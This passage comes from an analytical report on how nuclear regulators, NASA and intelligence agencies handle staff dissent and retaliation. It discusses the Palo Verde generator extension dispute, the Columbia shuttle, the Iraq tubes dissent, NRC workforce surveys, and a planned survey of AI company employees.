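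The largest penalty came later, in August 2020, and concerned other parts of TVA. The NRC (2020) issued a civil penalty of $606,942 because it found that two former employees had suffered adverse actions after raising concerns about a chilled environment. It also issued an order barring a senior executive from NRC-licensed work for five years. According to Utility Dive, a director had filed harassment complaints against both employees, and TVA later dismissed one of the two for alleged insubordination. A concerns program cannot protect staff if the company treats their complaints as misconduct. Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert* reports that TVA's lawyers had cited an employee's complaints about the work environment and reprisal as evidence that the employee was "disrespectful".

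### The Department of Energy's two programs

The Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear weapons laboratories and clean up old production sites, has two programs that contractors' staff can use. Its employee concerns program takes complaints about matters such as unsafe conditions, mismanagement and reprisal. Its differing professional opinion (DPO) program takes technical disagreements about the environment, safety or health and sends them for technical review.

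This arrangement would have suited the fuel dispute at Millstone, which was partly about whether the company was breaking its licence and partly about how much heat the pool could handle. An investigator can settle the licence question from documents, but the heat question needs engineers who can redo the calculation. Commercial plants are not required to provide a differing professional opinion (DPO) procedure, so an engineer there may have to present a disagreement about an estimate as a safety concern.

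The department's inspector general opened 45 retaliation investigations in fiscal year 2025, up from 5 the year before, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. The figures do not show how many of the employees who complained of retaliation had used either program.

### Recent allegations and investigations

The NRC's retaliation investigations have also increased, though from a low base. The agency opened 11 in fiscal year 2021, 10 in 2022, 16 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The average in the four years before the pandemic was 40, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026). The firm also noted that the agency had stopped publishing how many investigations substantiated wrongdoing, so outsiders can no longer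 tell from the annual reports how often employees win.

Employees often drop retaliation cases early. The NRC received 261 allegations of all kinds in 2024. By the end of April 2025, it had closed about a quarter of that year's retaliation cases that passed its initial test. In 83 per cent of the closed cases, the employee had withdrawn after being offered mediation or an investigation. The NRC had not substantiated any of the year's retaliation concerns, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

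A company can have a concerns program that staff hesitate to use, as happened at the St. Lucie plant in Florida. Allegations to the NRC from people at the site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. In June 2024 inspectors interviewed 12 people in departments such as engineering and maintenance. They said they felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment in which most operators would not take safety concerns up their chain of command. The NRC issued no chilling effect letters that year but carried out follow-up inspections, and in March 2025 inspectors found no new problems.

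Those findings depended on inspectors having time to talk to dozens of workers. In 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes to reactor oversight that reduce safety inspection resources by about 38 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*. If the cuts reduce these interviews, the NRC will depend more on workers who come forward themselves, and workers are least likely to do so at plants where they feel discouraged from raising concerns.

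## Case records of dissents about risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes some of its differing professional opinion (DPO) files, so outsiders can compare a dissenter's argument with the reviewers' findings and the final decision. One file concerns Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant about 60 miles west of Phoenix. The dissenter was a senior NRC manager who disagreed with the agency partly over a calculation.

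### Palo Verde: two extensions in three weeks

Each reactor at Palo Verde has two emergency diesel generators, which power cooling pumps and other safety equipment if the plant loses electricity from the grid. If nothing else fails, either generator is enough to handle any accident the plant was designed to withstand. On 15 December 2016, workers were testing one of Unit 3's generators, 3B, when a connecting rod broke and the engine threw out metal and oil. Dave Lochbaum, who directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, counted this in *Palo Verde* (2017) as the fifth such failure in a generator of that type at a US plant, and the second in the same cylinder of 3B.

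The licence had let a reactor run for 72 hours with one generator out of service, and in 2006 the NRC had extended that to 10 days. Repairs to 3B would take much longer. On 21 December the operator, Arizona Public Service, asked for 21 days, and the NRC agreed two days later. On 30 December the company asked for 62 days, and the NRC agreed on 4 January 2017. Under the NRC's guidance, staff were not supposed to consider requests for more than 14 days.

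The first approval rested mainly on backup equipment. Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, told the commissioners' assistants that the operator was bringing in three portable diesel generators and could also use the plant's two station blackout generators. The operator also had a portable pump to feed water to the steam generators, and would schedule no discretionary maintenance on the plant's remaining diesel generator, the switchyard or the power lines. The staff relied on a risk assessment for the second approval, and the Federal Register notice described the change as "risk-informed".

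Troy Pruett filed a DPO against each approval, the first on the day the NRC issued that approval and the second on 9 January. He ran the division that oversees the NRC's resident inspectors at Palo Verde and the other reactors in its Region IV.

### What Pruett and the agency disagreed about

Pruett was worried about a large pipe breaking while the grid was down. In that accident, water drains out of the reactor and the pumps must replace it quickly. Generator 3B would have started automatically and powered all its safety equipment within 40 seconds. Pruett said workers would need at least 20 minutes to start the substitutes by hand. The substitutes were better suited to a power failure without a pipe break, when a 20-minute delay matters much less because the water already in the reactor takes time to heat up and boil away. *Nuclear Leaks* (Lochbaum, 2017) quotes Pruett as writing that the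 NRC and the operator had "ignored" the pipe-break accident.

The agency answered that the other generator, 3A, still worked and could run its own set of pumps. The core would be in danger only if the pipe broke and both the grid and 3A failed. Plants must normally show that they can survive an accident with one extra equipment failure, but in a 1980 letter to plant owners, the NRC had described the time allowed for repairs as a temporary relaxation of that rule. The staff also judged that pipe breaks contributed little to the added risk, and that the total met the agency's limits "by a large margin" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2017, in reply to a separate petition).

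Both sides could be right about the facts, but they disagreed about how long a temporary relaxation can last. The argument from the 1980 letter contains no limit, so it applies equally to 10, 62 or 200 days. The NRC had accepted a limit elsewhere. In 2007 it endorsed an industry method for setting repair times that had a ceiling of 30 days, which it called a reasonable upper limit.

### The maintenance assumption

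The risk assessment for the extension used a simple formula, in which an "accident" means damage to the reactor core:

added accident probability = (accident rate with the generator out − normal rate) × days ÷ 365

Under the NRC's guide to such requests, both rates should account for the time that other equipment is normally out of service. But the operator's model assumed that no other equipment would be out for testing or maintenance.

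Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that, with nothing out for servicing, the normal rate is 1 accident per 100,000 years and the rate without the generator is 4. Suppose also that another vital component, such as a pump powered by 3A, is out for servicing 2 per cent of the time, and that the rate is 100 per 100,000 years while both it and the generator are out. The average rate without the generator is then 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 100, or about 5.9. Servicing raises the normal rate only to about 1.1, because both generators are available to make up for the missing pump.

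| | Calculation for 62 days | Added probability |
|---|---|---|
| No other equipment out | (4.0 − 1.0) × 62 ÷ 365 | 0.51 in 100,000 |
| Usual servicing | (5.9 − 1.1) × 62 ÷ 365 | 0.82 in 100,000 |

On these figures, leaving out the servicing makes the added risk look almost 40 per cent smaller than it is.

The assumption had some basis. The smaller figure would be correct if the plant really did no servicing for 62 days, and the guide lets an operator set maintenance time to zero for this kind of calculation, though an operator that also uses a maintenance-free plant as its baseline has to explain this. The DPO panel nevertheless concluded that the assumption was inconsistent with the guide and that the operator's commitment about routine maintenance and testing did not match the model. Lochbaum said the assumption meant that all the other emergency equipment would work perfectly. This overstates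 the fault, because the guide treats random breakdowns separately from time out for servicing, so a model can omit the servicing and still include the breakdowns.

An NRC analyst had used the same kind of calculation to decide whether the failure justified a special inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017), the report of that inspection, gives the result as an added probability of 3.7 in a million over an assumed 30 days. At the same rate, 62 days would add about 7.6 in a million. This was not the operator's estimate for the extension, and it was pessimistic because the analyst assumed that whatever had broken 3B could also break 3A and gave no credit for the portable equipment. The true risk therefore depended heavily on whether the two generators had the same flaw.

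### Eighteen observations and a divided panel

Pruett nominated one of the panel's four members. The panel reported on 5 June 2017 that it "was not unanimous in concluding" that the staff should have approved the extensions, but the majority upheld them. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum 2017) lists and explains the report's 18 observations.

Several of the panel's findings concerned the risk estimate. Besides its finding on the maintenance assumption, the panel found that the staff had not independently checked the operator's risk figures for the first approval. The NRC has its own computer models of each plant, but reviewers had no guidance on when to use them or how to judge whether an operator's assessment was good enough. The panel thought this assessment had deserved closer scrutiny.

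The panel criticised the staff's recorded reasoning in other observations. The staff had not documented how they evaluated the chance that 3A would fail for the same reason as 3B, or why 21 days was acceptable. The second approval required the operator to shut the reactor down if it found such a common cause, but the first did not, and in interviews the staff could not adequately explain the difference. They had also departed from the 14-day guidance without explaining why, and had cited the guidance for a statement about the likelihood of accidents that the panel could not find in it. Many of the remaining observations were advice, including that the agency consider a maximum outage time.

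Lochbaum wrote that he could not understand how the panel found so many reasons why Pruett was right and still concluded that Pruett was wrong. He also pointed out that management had chosen three of the panel's four members. His complaint is partly fair. Most of the panel's observations are about how the staff reached and explained their decision, and a badly explained decision can still be correct. But the maintenance assumption and the missing check affect the number behind the decision. Recalculating the risk would have addressed those two problems better than advice about future guidance.

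The DPO panel could interview the staff, so it learned more than an outsider could. In January 2017 Roy Mathew petitioned the NRC to withdraw both approvals. The agency rejected his petition in March because he had raised nothing that its staff had not already considered, and it told him that the staff had followed the 14-day guidance. In June the panel found that they had not strictly followed it.

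The DPO was still too slow to affect the reactor. Unit 3 ran for 57 days without the generator, according to *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup* (Randazzo, 2017), and the extension expired on 15 February. The head of the NRC office that had granted the extension did not rule on the dissents until 28 June, 170 days after Pruett filed the second one. Under the target of 11 to 21 business days that the NRC adopted in 2026, Pruett would have had an answer between 25 January and 8 February, when the generator was still out. A panel probably could not have made all 18 observations by then, but it could have told the agency to redo the calculation.

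### The comparison with D.C. Cook

In 2015 the owner of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan asked to run a reactor for up to 65 days with one of its two generators broken. NRC staff told the owner they intended to refuse, and the owner withdrew the request and shut the reactor down for about two months. The Palo Verde panel found no discernible difference between this request and the one for Palo Verde.

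Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, listed Cook among four decisions that he thought contradicted the Palo Verde approval. Another was a 2007 inspection finding against Palo Verde over a generator that had been unable to work for 18 days. This comparison is weaker because the finding concerned a reactor that had run past its 10-day limit with a generator out, whereas in 2017 the operator had permission and had brought in substitutes.

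The NRC replied to Lochbaum in September 2017. It said that Cook's owner had not found the root cause of the failure, could not rule out the same failure in the second generator, and had not shown that its risk model was technically acceptable. It said the staff had based their approval at Palo Verde partly on an identified root cause and a finding that the other generators did not share it. Cook's owner had also been unable to show that the reactor would survive a pipe break with the grid down and the second generator failed, which was essentially Pruett's scenario. The staff had given this as one reason for refusal, but the NRC now called that a mistake and resolved the contradiction between the two decisions by abandoning the stricter position.

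The root cause at Palo Verde was perhaps less settled in January than this reply suggests. NRC inspectors arrived on 6 February, a month after the second approval. They traced the broken rod to a fatigue crack and described a misalignment left over from the same engine's 1986 failure as the "most probable cause". They agreed with the operator's conclusions and found no violations. They also reported that the operator had found no sign of a shared flaw in the station's other diesels. This is good evidence that the reactor had been safer than the NRC analyst's pessimistic calculation implied, but the agency did not have it when it approved the extension.

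Pruett lost, but his dissents had an effect. In August 2017 the office responsible for the approvals adopted an action plan that included several of the panel's recommendations. Staff were to consider whether the NRC needed clearer guidance on long one-time extensions, and on maximum outage times even where the calculated risk was low. The September letter drew another dissent, a non-concurrence recorded on the sign-off sheet from R. Mathew, a reviewer in the agency's engineering division.

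### The Diablo Canyon earthquake dissent

Michael Peck had been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 scientists discovered the Shoreline fault just offshore. The plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported in 2011 that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes used in its design. Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report about the issue, and then, in July 2013, a differing professional opinion (DPO).

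The dispute arose because the plant had more than one design earthquake. Peck relied on the one with a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g, or 40 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. After geologists discovered the larger Hosgri fault during construction, the operator had also evaluated the plant for shaking of 0.75 g. The new estimates for the three faults fell between the two figures. The operator and the NRC compared them with the higher figure and concluded that the plant could withstand the shaking.

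Peck replied that passing the Hosgri evaluation did not prove that the equipment would pass the stricter analysis at the new levels of shaking, because the engineers had used different methods and assumptions for the Hosgri case, some of them less conservative. He argued that the reactors should not run until the operator had done the stricter analysis or obtained a change to its licence.

The panel disagreed with Peck, and the head of the responsible office ruled against him in May 2014. That August the Associated Press reported on his dissent, which the NRC had not yet published. In September the agency's senior career official denied his appeal.

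Peck, like Pruett, argued that the operator had not demonstrated safety in the way its licence required, and the agency replied that the danger was small. Someone can accept that reply and still think the dissenter was right about the licence. Reviewers who consider only whether there is an immediate safety problem will tend to reject such a dissent, although a licence condition is supposed to hold even when the regulator is confident of safety without it.

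### Dissents that won something

At the NRC, only one of the 25 appeals since 2008 changed the outcome. That count leaves out dissenters who won at the first decision and those who won on only some points.

At the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington State, a panel partly upheld a dissent. The operator had made an illegal shipment connected with cleaning out its spent fuel pool, and an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) challenged the inspection report's treatment of the causes. According to the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel ruled separately on the employee's numbered points. One objection was that the inspectors had accepted the operator's review of how far the problem extended. The panel marked this objection "substantiated" and could not understand why the inspectors had found the review appropriate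 when they had themselves listed other deficiencies, including poor procedures and inaccurate survey records. Separate rulings would have helped at Palo Verde, where readers had to match 18 observations to Pruett's arguments.

Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had a larger effect, but it took about ten years. In the early 1990s he objected to new criteria that let plants keep using steam generators with some cracked tubes. A steam generator has thousands of thin tubes, which separate the reactor's radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine. Hopenfeld argued that an accident such as a broken steam pipe could make many cracked tubes leak at once, letting radioactive water escape from the plant and leaving the core without cooling. The agency eventually gave his DPO to a group drawn from its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 2001 the group reported that plants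 could go on using the criteria, but that several of his technical points needed more work. The NRC then added that work to its research plan for steam generators.

Hopenfeld and Pruett both failed to overturn the decision they had challenged, but they changed what the agency studied afterwards. Guidance and research can outlast a single decision, and an office can agree to them more easily because nobody has to admit that a reactor should have been shut down.

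A dissenter may wait a long time for the outcome. One 2008 dissent concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for closing a generic safety issue, meaning a problem that affects many plants. The documents listed in the agency's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) show that the dissenter filed in October 2008, the panel reported in March 2009, and the first decision came in May. The appeal decision came that November, more than 13 months after he filed.

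### Columbia and NASA's dissent rule

The space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after engineers' doubts failed to reach decision-makers in a form they could use. Film of the launch on 16 January showed a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hitting the left wing. Engineers assigned to assess the damage wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three separate requests for pictures, none of which was fulfilled.

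Part of the problem was that managers wanted to know whether there was a firm requirement for the pictures. The engineers needed the pictures to prove that the damage was dangerous, but they had to show that it might be before they could get them. A dissent channel can create the same trap if it makes a dissenter prove an error before she can get the staff or data to look for it.

The engineers fell back on a computer model that NASA had tested only against much smaller pieces of debris. The model predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. They had good reason to be unsure, and their analysis did not cover the damage well. On 24 January, the mission managers were told in a short spoken summary that the foam strike did not threaten the flight. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had pressed for pictures,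 had written an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to his superiors. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

NASA later wrote a formal dissent procedure into its rules for managing programmes. A team member who is asked to support a decision can agree with it, disagree but support it anyway, or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write a joint memo that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. They present it to the next level of management, and the dissenter can take the dissent as far as NASA's Administrator.

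The joint memo would have made a great difference to Columbia's managers, who would have read that the engineers agreed on the size of the foam and the limits of the model, but that some thought a conclusion was impossible without pictures. With the disagreement in writing, a spoken summary could not have hidden it from them. Somebody still has to decide to use the procedure, though, and Rocha had held back because he was reluctant to go over his managers' heads.

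In June 2006, three years after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on another part of the tank might still break off. Administrator Michael Griffin openly overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections in writing but did not take the matter further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin knew the risk and had the objections in writing, which nobody had given Columbia's managers. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

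### Dissent printed in the Iraq estimate

National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative joint judgments of US intelligence agencies, can include an agency's dissent in the text itself, so readers see both the majority view and the objection. The agencies don't have to settle the disagreement first.

In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, most agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case that he was. Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, whose laboratories had the most expertise in centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's bureau accepted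 their judgment and thought artillery rockets more likely. The Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but based this on other evidence.

A careful reader of the classified estimate could therefore learn that the best-qualified experts on the tubes rejected the majority's view of them. Someone who only counted agencies would have missed this, because just one agency dissented on the overall nuclear judgment, which made the majority's case look stronger than its evidence about the tubes. After the invasion, US inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme and concluded that the tubes had most likely been for rockets.

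In the unclassified paper it released that October, the government reduced the dissent about the tubes to a remark that "some" specialists believed they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the paper for leaving out dissents and for dropping words that had marked the judgments as uncertain.

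Printing a dissent is quick. The State Department's objection appeared with the judgment it disputed, whereas Pruett's reached the public months after the generator was working again. But nobody has to answer a printed dissent. No panel examined the tubes and explained which experts were right, and a leader who preferred the majority view could adopt it without giving reasons. An organisation could combine the two designs by immediately printing the dissent beside the official risk estimate, then sending the technical dispute to reviewers.

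### What the files leave out

All of these records began with someone willing to object. In surveys of NRC staff in 2009 and 2012, about 15 per cent said they would not use the DPO program, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*. If those employees notice different problems from their colleagues, or work in offices with worse managers, the published cases are a poor sample of the agency's disagreements. Rocha's unsent e-mail is on record only because investigators looked for it after the shuttle was lost.

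The sample is narrowed further because a case may leave no public trace, whatever its outcome, if the dissenter does not ask for publication. Pruett did ask, by ticking a box on his form. When Lochbaum requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the NRC refused because its review was still open, and he first wrote about them from copies that someone had mailed to him. The NRC released the file on 21 July 2017, about five months after the reactor's extension had expired.

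You can seldom tell even from a complete file who was right about the size of a risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the NRC believed the Palo Verde extension added a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, and Pruett believed it added 1 in 1,000. The reactor got through the extension without that accident. The chance of this was 99.999 per cent if the NRC was right and 99.9 per cent if Pruett was, so the outcome was almost equally likely on either view.

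## Surveys of whether staff use the channels and what follows

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has asked its whole staff, including people who never filed a dissent, whether they would use its procedures and what they think would happen to them if they did. In a 1994 survey, 25 per cent of respondents thought the agency had a favourable climate for filing a differing professional opinion (DPO), and 40 per cent thought it did not. Some called filing "suicidal to your career".

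### Surveys of the whole workforce

Since 1998 a consultancy has surveyed NRC staff every few years for the agency's inspector general. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a partly redacted internal study of retaliation that compares the results over time. Of 3,670 employees, 2,561 (70 per cent) answered the 2015 survey. The table shows how many agreed with four statements in 2015 and in an earlier survey. The 2015 figure for raising any concern comes from *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018).

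| Statement | Earlier year | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up in the NRC most of the time | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | about 73% (2012) | 68% |
| My managers actively try to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The large improvements in the first two answers came before 2009, and the other two answers got significantly worse between 2012 and 2015. The survey also let people answer with a question mark, as 36 per cent did when asked whether managers try to prevent retaliation, so those who did not agree were not all afraid.

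One in five respondents had heard within the past year of someone who received a negative reaction after raising a differing view. That is about 510 people, but many may have heard about the same few cases.

About 62 per cent said they would be willing to use non-concurrence or a DPO in appropriate circumstances, and about 15 per cent said they would not. Most of the unwilling (82 per cent) gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. The survey had no question about why the remaining 23 per cent were unsure, although they outnumbered the unwilling. About a third of staff believed the procedures harmed careers and half did not know, which leaves roughly one in six who thought them harmless. So at least four in ten employees said they would be willing to file but were not confident that it was safe.

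These answers bear on the filing term in the three-factor formula, the chance that someone who notices an error files a dissent. About 12 per cent of all respondents (82 per cent of the 15 per cent) cited fear of consequences. If the agency could remove that fear, and everyone then did as they said, the willing share would rise from 62 to about 74 per cent, and the channel would correct about a fifth more errors. But ticking a box in a survey is much easier than challenging an office head in writing. Staff file only three or four DPOs a year, and nobody knows how many serious errors they notice, so the true filing rate could be far below 62 per cent.

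Employees who distrust their managers may also be more likely to ignore a survey. If everyone who did not answer in 2015 was afraid to raise concerns, about 47 per cent of the whole workforce felt free to raise them, compared with 78 per cent if none of them was afraid. The survey also missed people who had already left. In a separate survey of departing staff between 2014 and early 2017, 7 per cent of those who answered said fear of reprisal had influenced their decision to leave.

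A second source makes the extreme possibilities less likely. About 76 per cent of NRC staff responded to the Office of Personnel Management's annual survey of federal employees in 2017. Of these, 69 per cent believed they could raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences, close to the 68 per cent that the inspector general found two years earlier. Seventeen per cent disagreed, down from 20 per cent in 2016.

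### Results since 2020

The inspector general's next survey, in February 2020, reached 2,132 of 2,802 employees, or 76 per cent. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), scores had fallen since 2015 in all 12 categories that could be compared, the largest decline in seven rounds. Fewer than half of the answers about the dissent procedures were favourable, although that category's score had fallen less than most. Two of the worst declines since 2012 on the safety questions were in staff's confidence that managers properly resolved reported safety issues and in their belief that the agency's culture encouraged people to raise them.

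Opinions also varied with rank. Senior executives were at least ten points more favourable than the agency as a whole in every category. Staff without supervisory duties were significantly less favourable than average about the dissent procedures, and employees in the lower-middle pay grades were ten points below average. An executive who relies on her own sense of how safe dissent is will therefore tend to overestimate how readily her staff would file.

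The consultancy prepared for the survey with 13 interviews and four focus groups in late 2019. Some participants said that employees could raise concerns freely, especially in the regional offices, while others said that doing so carried a stigma. Some leaders thought that fear of reprisal had faded and that tighter schedules might now be a bigger source of disputes about safety. The revision of March 2026 tightened the schedules for dissents.

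Less is known about how staff feel under the new rules. More than 71.9 per cent of the NRC's employees took part in the 2024 federal survey, but the Office of Personnel Management cancelled the 2025 round. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit group, ran a substitute survey across the government and found that only 22.5 per cent of employees were confident they could report a suspected violation without retribution. In 2017, 75 per cent of NRC respondents said they could do this. The two figures come from different surveys of different groups of employees, so they do not measure how much confidence at the NRC has changed.

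The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop in June 2025 for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, with one session partly on DPOs. The organisers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals, which probably made the discussion franker. But former officials are poorly placed to judge how many current engineers are afraid.

### What people who had filed reported

In 2013 the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs the dissent procedures, surveyed employees who had filed non-concurrences since 2007, and it published the results in a 2014 assessment. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75 per cent of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 per cent thought they had missed promotions. A quarter reported verbal abuse by supervisors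 or colleagues. Only 32 per cent said that the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision.

These percentages may be based on very few people. The figures of 75, 63 and 25 per cent would fit six, five and two people out of eight. The 32 per cent must come from a larger group, since no number out of eight gives it, but that group cannot have been very large, because at the apparent maximum of 25 non-concurrences a year there were no more than about 175 cases from 2007 to 2013. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to answer.

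Even fewer DPO filers responded. The office surveyed them in 2013 and again in 2016, and the NRC redacted the results when it released the retaliation study. Lochbaum obtained an unredacted copy of one page. The 2013 percentages were multiples of 11, which suggests nine respondents. In 2016 every answer was either 0 or 100 per cent, so there may have been only one. Utility Dive reported that all the 2016 responses described exclusion from work and missed advancement, which sounds much more alarming to readers who don't know how few people may have responded.

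The NRC said it had withheld the figures to protect respondents, some of whom were publicly known because it had published their cases. Lochbaum called this reasoning bogus, because the survey was anonymous and the missing page named nobody. But if a dozen known people received the survey and only one replied, colleagues might well guess who it was. The agency could have met both concerns by combining the two rounds and publishing the number of respondents with a few general results. Because it withheld even that number, readers could not judge how much weight to give the answers.

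Filers' accounts also cannot show why their reviews got worse. In a 2010 audit, the inspector general confirmed that several people received lower ratings in the period immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause. An employee already on bad terms with her supervisor may be more likely both to dissent and to get a poor review. The agency could compare changes in filers' ratings with those of similar colleagues who had not filed to separate the two explanations.

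An NRC spokesman responded to the 2014 findings by citing the head of the agency's risk analysis division, who had objected to a staff paper and kept his job. A senior manager has more protection than most dissenters, so this example does little to reassure a junior engineer.

Harrison warned that filers who no longer trust the process to reach an appropriate decision may not file again, and protection from retaliation would do little for them.

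### The 2018 study of retaliation

Renee Pedersen, who had managed both dissent procedures for years, wrote the study of retaliation that circulated inside the NRC in January 2018. She defined a chilling effect as a condition in which an event, decision or failure to act makes people think that management is suppressing or discouraging concerns, or that raising one will lead to reprisal. She counted harassment by colleagues as reprisal, as well as punishment by managers.

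Pedersen argued that "perception is as important as reality". Suppose a manager cancels an engineer's training to save money, shortly after the engineer has repeatedly expressed a differing view. If he believes the manager is punishing him, he may stop objecting, and colleagues who hear of it may do the same. The argument is sound about how often staff will file dissents, since people act on what they believe, but it is less helpful in choosing a remedy, which depends on whether the belief is true. When such a belief is false, the manager can explain the budget and show that she cancelled other people's training too. When it is true, that explanation would be a lie, and the agency needs to discipline the manager.

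The study found that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a chilled work environment, partly because the NRC had collected so little data. The agency had asked staff in workforce surveys whether they feared retaliation or had heard of it, but never whether they had experienced it themselves for raising a concern. No single office counted complaints. When Pedersen asked several offices and the staff union, she found what appeared to be five reports in three years. The agency received about 30 harassment complaints a year under a policy that covered matters such as race and sex, and it looked into all of them. That policy did not cover harassment over technical dissent, and the NRC had no equivalent procedure for it, so the five reports cannot show that retaliation was rare.

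Dissenters' legal protection was also uncertain. In 2017 the NRC removed all references to protection under the Energy Reorganization Act from its staff training because it considered the law unsettled. The Department of Labor's guidance indicated that the NRC, as part of the federal government, was probably immune from investigation of complaints under the Act. However, the 2023 directive on DPOs still lists these complaints as a remedy.

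### The Union of Concerned Scientists' reading

Lochbaum, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the study made it "crystal clear" that the NRC had a chilled work environment. He argued that the agency met its own definition of one, because the surveys showed that many employees expected reprisal.

The conclusion follows from the words, but on that reading almost any large employer would have a chilled environment. The NRC's rule of thumb for power plants is a more useful test. The agency has historically treated a site as possibly needing management's attention when at least 20 per cent of employees say they fear retaliation. In Pedersen's synthesis of the surveys, about 20 per cent of NRC staff thought speaking up could lead to reprisal, so by its own standard the agency was a borderline case that deserved a closer look.

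Lochbaum also wrote that in every year but one since 1996, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all the nuclear plants combined, even though the plants employ far more people. But NRC employees who distrust their own agency have more reason to call an outside group than plant workers do, because plant workers can take their concerns to the NRC.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* compares the agency with Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004, partly because its owner had not made enough progress on safety culture. About 70 per cent of the plant's workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 69 per cent of NRC staff were willing to use the dissent procedures. Someone who would mention a problem to her boss might still hesitate to start a formal case, so the similar percentages probably indicate a healthier climate at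 the NRC than at the plant.

### What the agency did next

In June 2018 the NRC's executive director for operations ordered action on seven of Pedersen's nine proposals. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* described the agency's progress as of early 2019. The agency had planned to publicize the dissent procedures throughout that April and had begun to review its training. It had decided to set up a staff group to examine problems with the procedures but had not yet formed it. Managers had not yet chosen a design for the proposal with the most practical force, a neutral fact-finding process for employees who believed they had suffered retaliation for dissenting.

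The agency had also suggested new questions about the dissent procedures for the inspector general's next survey, which was then postponed from 2019 to 2020. Meanwhile, a group of managers reviewed the existing surveys, found neutral to slightly positive trends in willingness to use the procedures, and recommended nothing further.

The two proposals left out were an annual award for supporting people who raise concerns and a panel to advise supervisors on proposed personnel actions that might be, or appear, retaliatory. In one of Pedersen's examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because her non-concurrence was badly written. The panel might ask whether her other writing was also poor, and advise against the lower rating if it was not. Some members of the group that helped with the study thought such a panel was unnecessary. But the NRC had enforced a similar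 check at the Watts Bar plant, so its own dissenters had less protection of this kind than workers there.

### Staff at frontier AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey and offered them interviews. AIWI asks about awareness of concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels are available. As of June 2026, it had promised a report but had posted no results on the survey's page.

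AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, which makes it safer to answer but harder to check that the answers come from real employees. To check this, AIWI plans to recruit people in trusted ways, ask about details only insiders would know, and look for contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, an apparent contradiction that a worried employee would want explained before answering.

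An open invitation also leaves the response rate unknown. In a hypothetical survey, 200 of 10,000 eligible employees respond, and 80 of them fear retaliation. It would be accurate to report that 40 per cent of respondents were afraid, but the share of all employees could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if nobody else was afraid, to 98.8 per cent, if every non-respondent was. Confirming that all 200 responses were genuine would not narrow that range. The survey could still be useful for learning what people are afraid of and which channels they know about.

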